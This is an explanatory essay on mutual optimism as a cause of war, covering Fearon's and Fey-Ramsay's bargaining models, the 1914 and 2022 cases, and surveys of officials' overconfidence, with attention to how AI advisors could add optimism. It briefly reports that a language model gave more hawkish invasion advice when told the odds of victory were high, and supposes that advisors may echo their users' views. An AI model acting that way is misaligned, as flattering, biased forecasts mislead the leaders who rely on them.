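# Overconfidence in AI Advisors and Mutual Optimism Before Wars

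## What is mutual optimism, and why can it prevent a peaceful settlement?

In the study of why wars begin, mutual optimism describes two rivals whose expectations about a war between them are too favourable to both be true. Historians and political scientists have argued about it for some fifty years, since long before AI advisors existed.

AI advisors, meaning AI systems that give leaders or their staff forecasts, assessments or recommendations while people decide, could be a new source of mutual optimism. Two hostile governments might each consult an AI advisor and read that they would probably win. The two forecasts cannot both be right, but neither government sees the other's, and each has some reason to trust its own. The governments might then fight over something they could have divided. No known war has begun this way, so the evidence has to come from older wars, theory, and research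 on AI forecasts and the people who read them. Theory provides a measure of how much optimism makes a settlement impossible.

### Blainey's claim

The historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the idea of mutual optimism its best-known form in *The Causes of War* (1973). He argued that war usually grows out of a diplomatic crisis that the parties cannot solve because they hold "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power" (quoted in Slantchev and Tarar's 2011 paper, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*). When rivals agree about who is stronger, the weaker one gives way and they settle. When they disagree, each demands what it thinks its strength can win, and the demands are incompatible. Blainey called war "a dispute about measurements" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). Fighting provides the measurement, and peace follows once the belligerents roughly agree on the result.

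A later review for the Hoover Institution quotes Blainey's view that war is highly likely if two nations disagree deeply on a vital issue and both expect an easy victory, but unlikely if neither is confident or if they expect to win only after long fighting. He also held that a clear preponderance of power keeps the peace better than a balance does. This fits his broader view, since a lopsided contest leaves less room for disagreement about who would win.

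Blainey drew these conclusions from about three centuries of wars, but he was vague about how disagreement leads to fighting. Rivals who disagree about their odds of winning can still bargain, and war is a very destructive way to settle that disagreement.

### Why war is a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, makes war's destruction of lives and property central to the problem. Whatever division of the spoils a war ends with, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand. Showing that each government expected to gain from war therefore explains little without also showing what kept them from finding a deal that both preferred.

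In his model, states A and B dispute a good of size 1, such as a stretch of territory, which they can divide at any point. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability $p$, and war costs A $c_A$ and B $c_B$, measured as fractions of the good's value. Fighting is then worth $p - c_A$ to A, on average, and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. A will accept any share above $p - c_A$, and B will accept any division that leaves A with less than $p + c_B$. The divisions between those two points, which both sides prefer to war, make up the bargaining range. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, so a deal exists as long as war costs anything.

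In Fearon's example, two players can agree to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31.

In the lecture notes *Rationalist Theories of War*, Slantchev (2014) points out that even a state that is certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because it can still impose costs on its conqueror. If A would surely win a prize worth 1 at a cost of 0.1, A should settle for anything above 0.9. Slantchev also notes that rivals who agree about the odds of winning can never both prefer war to the existing border. If one of them does, the other will gain by conceding enough to satisfy it.

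The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception) and that the good in dispute can be divided. Fearon thinks such goods can usually be divided in principle, since states can add money or other issues to a deal.

### How much optimism is too much

So far both sides have used the same $p$. Now A puts its own chance of victory at $p_A$, and B puts its own at $p_B$. If the two estimates were consistent, they would add up to 1. The excess optimism is the amount by which their sum exceeds 1.

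A holds out for at least $p_A - c_A$ and B for at least $p_B - c_B$. If those two demands add up to more than 1, there isn't enough of the good to go round. Rearranged, that gives the condition:

$$p_A + p_B - 1 > c_A + c_B$$

In words, no settlement satisfies both sides when excess optimism is greater than their combined costs of war.

If A puts its chance of winning a war at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, the two estimates add up to 1.3, so excess optimism is 0.3. When war would cost each side 0.1, A demands at least 0.6 of the disputed good and B demands at least 0.5. Those demands total 1.1 of a good worth 1, so no settlement can satisfy both. If war would instead cost each side 0.2, the same estimates lead A to demand 0.5 and B to demand 0.4, and both would accept any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6. A higher cost of war can therefore make a settlement possible even when both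 sides remain just as optimistic.

In Fearon's money example, where fighting costs each player $20, no bargain is possible if both are certain of winning, because each wants at least $80. But by the condition above, both could put their chances at just under 70% and a narrow range of agreements would remain. So two governments whose advisors both forecast a probable victory are not bound to fight for that reason alone. And because excess optimism can never be more than 1, no forecast about winning can eliminate the bargaining range if each side expects the war to cost it more than half of what is at stake.

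Mutual optimism doesn't require both rivals to think they are the favourite. Fey and Ramsay (2007) point out in a footnote to *Mutual Optimism and War* that the two estimates only have to be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a weak state puts its chance of winning at 0.3, its strong neighbour puts its own at 0.9, and war costs each of them 0.05. Their demands are then 0.25 and 0.85, which again add up to 1.1. Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, when, on Fearon's account, Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance and Russia's leaders were almost sure of victory.

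Once the condition holds, no border satisfies both sides. In the first example, suppose that the existing border gives A 0.55 and B 0.45. A wants at least 0.6 and B wants at least 0.5, so each would rather fight than accept it. Slantchev showed that rivals who agree about the odds cannot both prefer war to the existing border.

The bargaining range has vanished only from the rivals' point of view. There is a single true probability that A would win, and at that probability a deal still exists. If it is 0.5 in the first example, any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 would leave both sides better off than war would. Fearon thinks rational leaders should know that such a deal exists even while they disagree about the probability, and theorists dispute whether leaders who knew this could stay optimistic at all. Optimism shows why each side refuses the other's terms, but Slantchev and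 Tarar call it "only a starting point" because someone must still choose to attack. A surviving range does not guarantee peace either, because one side can demand more than its rival will concede.

### Which optimism counts

A leader's expectations of a war cover more than who would win. Slantchev and Tarar also list its cost, its length, the behaviour of allies and hostile states, and the ability of the economy and population to keep going. According to the Hoover review, Blainey's list of factors in judgements of strength includes military force, the likely conduct of outsiders, memories of the last war and the personalities of the leaders. An AI advisor could assess one of these factors well and be badly wrong about another.

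Optimism about cost affects the right-hand side of the condition, which depends on the costs each side expects, not on what the war would really cost. If war would truly cost each side 0.2, the earlier estimates of 0.7 and 0.6 leave room for a deal when both sides judge that cost correctly, but not when both believe it would be 0.1. Low expected costs cannot rule out a deal by themselves, though. If the rivals agree on the odds of victory, a range of acceptable settlements remains as long as both expect war to cost them something. Optimism about cost lowers the amount of optimism about victory needed to block a settlement.

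Optimism about a war's length is mostly optimism about its toll in lives and money, because a short war usually takes less of both. It may also raise a side's estimate of its chance of victory, if that side would win a quick campaign but lose a long one.

The condition does not capture optimism about the rival's resolve. Suppose that both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.5 and that war costs each of them 0.1. Excess optimism is zero, and any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 would keep the peace. But A thinks war would cost B 0.3, and so expects B to accept any share for A below 0.8. A seizes 0.75. B will actually accept no more than 0.6, so it fights. Fearon used this kind of case to correct Blainey: rivals can agree completely about relative power and still go to war because one of them misjudges how much the other is willing to bear. An advisor's good record at predicting who would win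 a war is therefore no evidence of a good record at predicting whether a rival would fight.

AI advisors may recommend actions as well as forecast outcomes, and the estimated chance of victory can influence what they recommend. *The Prompt War* (2025) tested this by giving a language model military scenarios that stated the chance of victory and having it score the case for invading, 100 times per scenario. When the stated chance was high, the scores were higher on average and varied more from run to run. The study used one model and invented scenarios, so it is weak evidence about real military staffs, but it suggests that giving such a system a more optimistic estimate will lead to more hawkish advice.

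### Private information and commitment problems

Two other explanations of war sit close to mutual optimism, and writers often run the three together.

One possible source of mutual optimism is private information, meaning what one side knows about its strength, plans or resolve and the other does not. Fearon names two more. Emotion may bias leaders' estimates, for instance when they believe their own rhetoric about their troops' courage. Or war may be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different answers. Any of these could operate through an AI advisor. A government could feed its secrets into its own system, two systems could weigh the same facts differently, and a system could lean towards the view its user already favours.

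When private information prevents a settlement, states could share it, but Fearon argues that they have good reasons to bluff and to hide what they know. Slantchev gives the example of China, which secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in 1950. Revealing them might have deterred the American advance, but it might also have led American aircraft to bomb them.

A commitment problem can arise without any disagreement. Both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but at least one cannot trust the other to honour it later. The usual cause is a shift in power. The following example adds numbers to a two-round version in Slantchev's lecture notes. A and B divide a good worth 1 today and again tomorrow, and a war today settles both rounds. Both agree that A would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.2 tomorrow, and that war costs each side 0.1. Fighting now is worth 1.5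 to A (0.8 of a total of 2, less the cost). Peace now gives A at most the whole good today and 0.3 tomorrow, the most that a stronger B would concede. That totals 1.3, so A attacks. Both sides would have done better by splitting the good 0.8 to 0.2 in each round, which would give A 1.6 instead of 1.5 and B 0.4 instead of 0.3. B can promise that split today, but will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger tomorrow.

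Excess optimism is zero throughout this example. Powell (2006) also treats disputes over indivisible goods as commitment problems rather than a separate cause of war. Optimism is also not necessary for war when either side can start one alone, since wars in a model by Fey and Ramsay (2019) can begin with both sides pessimistic about their chances.

AI may also affect commitment problems in a way unrelated to advice. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a forum essay, argues that very fast technical change could weaken the arrangements that now hold states to their word, many of which depend on the parties expecting to deal with each other repeatedly. Better forecasts would not fix that. In the two-round example, both sides forecast the shift in power perfectly, and A attacks partly because the forecast is accurate.

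## Did past wars begin with both sides expecting to win?

A historian would need both governments' estimates of their chances and costs, written before the fighting, to show that mutual optimism blocked a settlement. Such pairs of estimates hardly ever exist, because leaders seldom put a number on their odds. Historians instead use speeches, war plans, minutes and memoirs, and some have drawn a very strong conclusion from them.

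### Van Evera's claim

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera concluded that "at least some false optimism about relative power ..." Dominic Johnson, who studies overconfidence and war at Oxford, quotes him in *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Johnson agrees and thinks the pattern holds for defenders as well as attackers.

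In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera calls a government falsely optimistic if it exaggerates its chances of winning a crisis or war, or underestimates what a war would cost. He thinks the losing side would often decline to fight if it could foresee the outcome. He names four other conditions that make war more likely: an advantage in moving first, sharp shifts in power, resources that help their owner seize more, and easy conquest. He thinks these four are rare, though governments often imagine them, but he does not call false optimism rare.

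The claim about 1740 is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it requires only that one side was optimistic, by any amount. A government that puts its chances of winning at 0.55 when they are really 0.5 would count. If its rival judges the odds correctly, excess optimism is 0.05, and a deal is still possible as long as war would cost the two sides together more than a twentieth of the value of what they are fighting over. Optimism that came before a war also did not necessarily cause it.

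Johnson's examples from the Second World War include one-sided cases as well as mutual ones. He writes that Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated Germany, that Germany underestimated Britain and the Soviet Union, and that Japan underestimated the United States. In his account, the error was mutual between Germany and Britain and between Germany and the Soviet Union, but he mentions no American underestimation of Japan.

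Van Evera ran ten case studies on first-move advantages, power shifts and easy conquest, but none on false optimism. The claim about "every major war" also depends on which wars are counted. His teaching handout *Great Wars of European History, 1740-* counts the Seven Years' War as two wars and includes the American Revolution while calling it a "sidebar".

### 1914

The First World War is the standard example of a war that both sides expected to win. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn its armies on Russia. France planned an offensive and counted on a quick Russian attack in the east. Russia had more reason for caution than any other great power, since it had lost to Japan nine years earlier, but according to Johnson's RSIS commentary, it planned a simultaneous three-pronged attack on Germany and Austria-Hungary. In a much-repeated story, the Kaiser told departing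 German troops they would be home before the leaves fell.

Some of the same people were much gloomier in private. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, had warned the Kaiser years before that the next war would be a long struggle between whole peoples. In late July 1914 he wrote to the chancellor that a general war would ruin the culture of nearly all Europe for decades. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, had inspired a newspaper article that spring that declared Russia ready. At the ministers' meeting of 24 July he admitted that rearmament was incomplete and Russia could not assume it was superior to Germany and Austria-Hungary, but he still supported a firm line.

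Public boasts are poor evidence of what leaders believed, because governments have reason to sound confident before a war, to deter enemies, reassure allies and encourage troops. This seriously weakens the evidence for the familiar picture of 1914, which relies heavily on such statements. War plans are better evidence, because a government that commits its army to a plan presumably thinks the plan might work. But a general staff may plan for a quick victory because it expects to lose a long war, even if it also doubts that it can win a short one.

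Moltke's fears about the future also point to a different cause. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled Moltke telling him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies. This is a commitment problem caused by shifting power, and it could have led to war even if everyone had agreed about the odds. In his lecture notes, *What Were They Thinking?*, Van Evera accepts that false pessimism about one's ability to defend oneself can also cause war. He also sees more than optimism in 1914. *Causes of War* includes it among the wars that plausibly came from real or imagined first-move advantages, and devotes a chapter to it as a test of whether belief in easy conquest leads to war.

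Of Germany's misjudgements, the one about Britain had the clearest effect on decisions. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped that Britain would stay neutral. When the British foreign secretary warned on 29 July that it might not, Bethmann Hollweg began pressing Austria-Hungary to accept mediation, too late to stop the crisis. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) distinguishes errors about an adversary's capabilities and intentions from errors about those of third states, and treats military overconfidence as only one of several routes from misperception to war. Germany's mistake was about a third state's intentions, but it also made victory look likelier than it was.

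On this evidence, both alliances went to war with some false hopes, which is all that Van Evera's claim requires. It is impossible to say whether their optimism exceeded the costs they expected. Moltke's memorandum suggests that at least one central figure expected enormous costs, which would have left more room for a deal.

### Russia and Ukraine in 2022

The evidence of Russian optimism in February 2022 is much stronger, because it comes from Russia's actions. Russia invaded a country of some 40 million people with fewer than 200,000 troops and tried to seize Kyiv in the first days. On 26 February the state news agency RIA Novosti published, and then withdrew, an article that celebrated victory as if the war were over. Johnson adds that Russia misjudged Ukraine's ability and will to resist, the breadth of international sanctions and the support that Ukraine would get from NATO countries.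 These were separate errors, and all of them made an attack look more promising.

Johnson's explanation is that two biases worked together. People tend to exaggerate threats from others and overrate their own abilities, so a government can fear its rival and still be confident of beating it. In his view, Russia exaggerated the threat it faced and believed war would remove it.

Ukraine's expectations are harder to establish. On 28 January 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky complained to foreign reporters that talk of imminent war was spreading panic and hurting the economy. That August he told the *Washington Post* that open warnings would have cost Ukraine billions of dollars a month and left it weaker when the attack came. His calm in January was therefore partly deliberate. To the extent it was sincere, it reflected optimism that Russia would not attack, rather than confidence that Ukraine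 would win a war.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is strong evidence of Russian overconfidence, but much weaker evidence that the two governments disagreed about Ukraine's chances. They could have disagreed even if Ukraine's leaders did not think they were likely to win, but neither government has published its estimate. Ukraine may have rated its chances as low as Russia did and fought anyway, because surrender would have ended its independence or because it could not trust Russia to stop at whatever it was given.

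### Hindsight, and the crises that ended in peace

Johnson notes that many outside observers also expected a quick Russian victory, which makes the Russian error harder to judge. An expectation can be reasonable when people form it and still turn out wrong, but writers who know how the war went tend to see every failed estimate as foolish. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses. The general may have judged poorly or been unlucky, and only a large set of such judgements could show which.

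Hindsight considerably weakens Van Evera's claim, because most wars have a loser, and any loser who had hoped to win looks optimistic afterwards. This is less of a problem for mutual optimism, because if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent, they are inconsistent whoever wins. But historians need both estimates to check this.

Another objection is that a list of wars leaves out crises that ended peacefully, so it cannot show whether optimism was any rarer in those. Blainey saw this problem. The Hoover Institution review quotes his remark that at least one nation miscalculated its bargaining power on the eve of every war, so that "every war comes from a misunderstanding" in that sense. He therefore dismissed misunderstanding as a description of war presented as an explanation. The objection is strongest against claims about "every" war, because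 if leaders are nearly always somewhat optimistic, optimism will precede peaceful settlements as well as wars.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, turns this into a general argument about uncertainty. If some pattern of beliefs reliably led to war, leaders who could see the pattern would know that war was coming and would settle. Leaders must therefore be uncertain in crises that end peacefully as well as in those that end in war, so researchers cannot use uncertainty alone to distinguish the two unless they know more than the leaders did.

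The crises of 1911 and 1914 offer a rare chance to compare decisions by the same government. In 1911 France and Germany quarrelled over Morocco, and the French prime minister, Joseph Caillaux, asked his army chief, Joseph Joffre, whether France had a 70% chance of victory. Joffre said no, and Caillaux chose to negotiate. By September 1912 Russia's ambassador in Paris was reporting that French military experts had become very optimistic about a general war fought alongside Russia. In 1914 France did not restrain Russia. Two crises are weak evidence, and other things changed between them, but the sequence is what one would expect if estimates of victory influenced French decisions.

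In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub looked for the same effect in a large body of disputes, using secret alliances as a measurable source of optimism. A government knows its own secret allies but not its rival's, so each side may think itself stronger than it is. According to the Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War: When the Unknown Creates False Optimism*, Bas and Schub used a standard index of national capabilities to add up each side's strength as that side would have seen it, counting its own capabilities, those of its public and secret allies, and its best guess at the rival's. From these totals they calculated the chance of victory each side would have assigned itself. The two chances add up to one without secret alliances, but can add up to more with them.

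They then compared these sums with a record of when militarised disputes between states began, allowing for relative power, distance, type of government and existing alliances. Mutual optimism raised the likelihood of a dispute from 2.7% to 4.3%. Increasing the sum of the two chances from 0.8 to 1.3 raised the likelihood from 2.6% to 3.1%.

This is the best available answer to the complaint about peaceful cases, because the data include pairs of states that were optimistic and did not fight. It also fits the exception in Gartzke's argument, since Bas and Schub know about treaties that one of the governments did not know about. The effect is modest. The likelihood of a dispute rose in relative terms by about three-fifths in the first comparison and a fifth in the second, but in both, more than 95% of the optimistic cases produced no dispute. Militarised disputes also include threats and shows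 of force, and most of them never become wars.

Bas and Schub also inferred what leaders believed instead of observing it. A government might have guessed at its rival's secret treaty, or might never have made the calculation. But the Chicago Policy Review suggests that the true effect may be larger, because the data omit alliances that are still secret and secret clauses in public treaties.

Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, in which both sides were optimistic but settled without war. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia resisted, hoping for Russian support. The two had different expectations about whether Germany would step in, which made the crisis worse. In March 1909 Germany made its support for Austria-Hungary plain, and Russia gave way, followed by Serbia. That signal was enough to remove the optimism, and once everyone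 could see which side was stronger, the weaker one conceded, as Blainey would have predicted.

### Did the attackers win?

Some political scientists doubt that miscalculation causes most wars. According to Lindley, Richard Betts thinks states mostly fight deliberately, for strategic ends, while Van Evera puts much more weight on error. Lindley proposed roughly measuring miscalculation by counting how many states lost wars they had started, attacked stronger opponents, or won at first and then faced a hostile coalition.

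Lindley and Ryan Schildkraut then built a database for the purpose. In *Is War Rational?*, they report that states that started wars before 1900 won more than 70% of the time. That record counts against any theory in which most aggressors badly misjudge their chances.

Attackers' win rates are weaker evidence about mutual optimism, because the database does not record what either side expected. An attacker that wins 70% of the time is well calibrated if it expected a 70% chance of winning and overconfident if it expected 95%. The defenders' beliefs matter just as much. If attackers correctly put their chances at 70% and defenders put theirs at 50%, excess optimism is 0.2 and comes entirely from the side that usually lost. Some defenders may have had no choice but to fight, since a state can be attacked after rejecting terms that no government would accept.

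### How overconfident are officials?

Historical cases can show that particular leaders were wrong, but experiments can test whether people are generally too confident and whether the confident ones are more aggressive. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had about 200 volunteers play national leaders in a simulated dispute over diamond deposits, after predicting how well they would do against the other players. On average, they expected to do better than they did. The more overconfident players were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks. Men were more overconfident than women and more likely to attack. Testosterone was related to expectations of success across the whole group but not among men or women separately, so the experiment could not distinguish its influence from other differences between the sexes.

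The experiment provides evidence that the historical record lacks, because the players stated their expectations before they decided whether to attack. But they were volunteers in a game, with no lives at stake and no general staff to advise them. The experimenters also did not manipulate the players' confidence, so another trait, such as competitiveness, could explain both the high expectations and the attacks.

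Friedman studied people much closer to real decisions. Between 2015 and 2023, he surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, nearly three-quarters of them serving military officers. They were attending four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College, and in most groups over 90% took part. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials made more than 63,000 judgements in all.

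The officials were badly overconfident:

| Probability the officials gave | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

When the officials claimed complete certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Amateurs in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better, though on different questions. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. Friedman scored each official by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they did know something about the subjects, but their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit.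 Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

Overconfidence here means too much certainty, which is not the same as optimism about one's own side. If two rivals both give the same state a 0.9 chance of winning, both may be far too certain, but they agree on the likely winner and can bargain on that basis. Overconfidence produces mutual optimism only if something pushes each side's certainty in its own favour.

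Friedman found one such push by writing two opposite versions of some questions and giving each to half of the participants. One half might estimate the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100%, but the total averaged 110% over 280 questions and exceeded 100% for 244 of them. People apparently find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false.

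The parallel with war is close because each side's staff estimates its own country's chance of winning, and so starts from the claim it is inclined to confirm. If their estimates were skewed as much as the answers Friedman collected, excess optimism would be about 0.1 even without patriotism, secrecy or wishful thinking. That alone would block a settlement only if both sides expected the war to do them little damage. Friedman himself connects his findings to mutual optimism, although none of his paired questions asked officials about their own country's chances in a war.

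Brief training improved officials' scores slightly. Before answering, a randomly chosen group of 689 officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph of the results. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not read it (lower is better), and nearly all of the gain came from giving less extreme probabilities. Friedman regards this as evidence that governments could reduce the bias cheaply. However, the improvement was only about a quarter of the standard deviation, and the trained group still did worse on average than someone who answered 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the study could not show whether the effect lasted.

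Officials put less effort into a questionnaire than into a real decision, and Friedman treats their survey answers as intuitions, which are only one influence on policy. His sample also leaves out China and other countries that do not send officials to NATO-linked colleges. Officials who answered in words instead of numbers were overconfident too, and were wrong about 32% of the statements they called "almost certain". They were even more overconfident about forecasts, which are closer to what a war council has to judge, than about facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

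Studies of real intelligence work are more encouraging. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. A third study, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. The analysts in these studies had time, colleagues and a professional reputation to protect, all of which may have helped. But careful analysis does not always reach decision-makers. Friedman's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and relied on an intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country after Saddam Hussein fell.

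## Can two rational leaders both be optimistic and still fight?

Two leaders can both be optimistic without the poor judgement shown by the officials in Friedman's surveys, because each might hold an accurate secret report that favours their own side. In 2007 Fey and Ramsay argued that such optimism cannot lead rational leaders to war. A leader who sees that a rival is ready to fight should consider what the rival must know, and in Fey and Ramsay's model two leaders who both do this will settle.

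### The dice game

Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own number. Each then says whether they want to play. If both do, the player with the higher number gains 1 and the other loses 1, while a tie is worth 0. Each also loses a small amount $c$, less than 1/6, for playing. If either declines, both get 0.

Alice first considers only her own roll. With a 4, she would beat three of Bob's six possible numbers and lose to two, so her expected gain is 1/6, slightly more than the cost. A 5 or a 6 is better still, and with a 3 or less she expects to lose. The same is true for Bob. If they reasoned no further, they would play whenever both had rolled 4 or more, which happens in a quarter of all rounds. Both would expect to gain, even though playing always leaves them worse off in total.

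But Alice knows that Bob will not play with a 3 or less. If he agrees, he must have at least a 4, so with a 4 of her own she can at best tie, and she should decline. Bob should decline with a 4 for the same reason. Anyone who agrees must then have at least a 5, so a player with a 5 can at best tie and should also decline. If both play only with a 6, every game is a tie that costs each of them $c$, so they never play, whatever they roll.

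In Fey and Ramsay's analogy, the dice are secret reports on troops or allies and the game is a war. They also count advisors' input as private information. On that view, an AI advisor's forecast is another die that only one side can see, and a favourable forecast loses its value once the rival also proves willing to fight.

Both players have to follow the reasoning to the end. Suppose Bob stops at the first step and plays any 4, 5 or 6, and Alice knows this. She should then play whenever she has a 6, because she beats a 4 or a 5 and ties with a 6. She gains 2/3 on average, minus the cost. So one careless player is enough for the game to take place, and the careful player is right to be optimistic.

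### The theorem

Fey and Ramsay proved a general result for two countries with any private information about who would win, what war would cost and what negotiations would yield. The countries share a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information, and each draws every inference its information allows. War is a public event, so both know when they are about to fight. It happens only if both stand firm, because either side can choose a settlement instead. The terms of the settlement may depend on the facts but not on how the two behaved in the crisis. Under these assumptions, war does not occur in any equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies that neither side would gain by abandoning alone.

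The proof is short. Suppose there were such an equilibrium, and let $W$ be all the circumstances in which it leads to war. Write $p_i$ for country $i$'s chance of winning, $r_i$ for its share in a settlement and $c_i$ for its cost of war. Each country must expect at least as much from war as from settling, or it would settle. Because war is public, both countries know that they are somewhere in $W$, so this must hold for each of them on average over the same set:

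$$E[p_i \mid W] \ge E[r_i \mid W] + E[c_i \mid W]$$

Adding the two countries' versions together gives 1 on the left, because their chances of winning sum to 1, and 1 plus the combined cost of war on the right, because their shares also sum to 1. This is impossible because war costs something.

Economists had already proved a similar result about trade, that two rational people cannot both knowingly expect to profit from the same bet. Fey and Ramsay use a hotline to explain the intuition for war. If two countries both know they are about to fight and can still call each other, at least one will want to call with an offer that the other will accept.

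### How bad can the reasoning get?

Real leaders miss things, so Fey and Ramsay examined how much bad reasoning the theorem allows. They found that with a common prior and a public war, it allows a good deal, as long as each leader's thinking meets two conditions.

The first is that a leader never rules out the true state of the world. Without this condition, a leader who would certainly lose could be sure of victory and go to war out of optimism.

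The second condition, nestedness, allows leaders to ignore information, but it restricts how the possibilities they consider can vary between situations. For any two situations, either the two sets of possibilities a leader would consider have nothing in common or one contains the other. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) gives the example of a ruler who would recognise a coming victory but never a certain defeat. This ruler considers only victory when victory is coming, and both outcomes when defeat is coming. The first set is inside the second, so the ruler meets the condition, and mutual optimism still cannot cause a war that needs both sides' consent.

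An example in the appendix of the 2007 paper shows how the theorem fails without nestedness. The numbers come from the paper, and the story is added here. A government is planning an attack that will succeed unless the enemy has a secret ally or hidden air defences. Given that the two countries fight, there is a 2/7 chance that the enemy has the ally, a 2/7 chance that it has the air defences, and a 3/7 chance that it has neither.

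If the enemy has neither, the government knows it. If the enemy has the ally, the government correctly rules out air defences but thinks there may be no ally, failing to notice that it would have received an all-clear if the enemy had neither. If the enemy has air defences, the government makes the same kind of mistake, ruling out the ally but thinking there may be no air defences. The two sets of possibilities ("ally or nothing" and "air defences or nothing") overlap, but neither contains the other.

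Whenever one of the dangers is real, this government puts its chance of winning at 3/5. Its true chance across the three situations is 3/7. It counts the favourable possibility every time but never more than one of the dangers. The enemy, which knows only that one of the three situations holds, correctly puts its own chance at 4/7. The estimates add up to about 1.17. If a settlement would split the disputed good equally and war would cost each side 0.05, both prefer to fight. (One threshold in the published appendix reads 4/7 where the arithmetic gives 3/7, which does not affect the conclusion.)

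The government would have been safer if it had ruled out fewer situations. If it had considered all three possible when the enemy had air defences, it would have put its chance of winning at 3/7 and preferred to settle. When either of the two conditions fails, war is not inevitable, but there are cases in which both sides fight because of what they believe.

### Unlike priors

Leaders can also reason perfectly but start from different prior beliefs. In a 2004 model by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, rivals without a common prior can go to war. Fey and Ramsay showed that every game between flawed reasoners with a common prior has an equivalent game between perfect reasoners with different priors, and vice versa. They prefer to model flawed reasoning because different priors leave the source of the disagreement unexplained. The equivalence means that some differences in priors are harmless,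 just as some kinds of inattention are.

The dice game can show a harmful difference. Suppose Alice is convinced that she wins ties, Bob is convinced that he does, and each knows what the other thinks. Neither should play a 5 against someone who plays only sixes. But with a 6, each expects to win outright, so if both roll a 6, they play. Bob's willingness to play doesn't deter Alice, because she already expected him to have a 6 and to be wrong about ties. The military equivalent would be two governments that agree their armies are evenly matched but disagree about whose doctrine wins between equals.

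Slantchev and Tarar describe the same stubbornness in leaders who are not rational. A leader who is sure of being stronger, and who thinks the rival can't see this, will take the rival's readiness to fight as a sign of the rival's misjudgment and remain just as confident.

### The gamble over an offer

Slantchev and Tarar did not think war required such stubbornness. In a 2011 paper, they argued that Fey and Ramsay had left out how optimism leads to fighting. Leaders make demands and offers, and an optimistic leader may offer the other side too little.

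In their model, a satisfied state, S, faces a dissatisfied state, D, which prefers war to the existing border. S makes one offer to move the border, and if D refuses, they fight. D knows whether it is strong or weak. S does not, and thinks D is strong with probability $q$.

Suppose a strong D would win with probability 0.8 and a weak D with probability 0.4, and that war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 to a strong D and 0.3 to a weak one, so S has only two offers worth considering, 0.7 and 0.3.

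| S offers D | If D is strong | If D is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 of the good | D accepts, S keeps 0.3 | D accepts, S keeps 0.3 |
| 0.3 of the good | War, worth 0.1 to S | D accepts, S keeps 0.7 |

The smaller offer is a gamble. It gains S 0.4 if D is weak and loses S 0.2 if D is strong, so it pays unless D is more than twice as likely to be strong as weak. Slantchev and Tarar give the general threshold:

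$$k = \frac{p_h - p_w}{p_h - p_w + c_D + c_S}$$

Here $p_h$ and $p_w$ are the chances of victory for a strong and a weak D, and the other two terms are the costs of war. With these numbers $k$ is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If $q$ is above 2/3, S makes the larger offer and avoids war. If $q$ is lower, S offers 0.3, and war follows whenever D is strong. Slantchev and Tarar call S optimistic when $q$ is below $k$, and D optimistic when it is strong. By those definitions, war occurs in their model exactly when both are optimistic.

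This war can happen with less optimism than it takes to empty the bargaining range. Suppose $q$ is 0.6. S then puts its own chance of winning at 0.36 and a strong D puts its own at 0.8, so excess optimism is 0.16, less than the combined cost of 0.2. Both would prefer any division that gives D between 0.7 and 0.74 to war. But offering 0.3 gives S an average of 0.34, while offering 0.7 gives it 0.3. S therefore offers 0.3, which a strong D rejects, so the chance of war is 60%.

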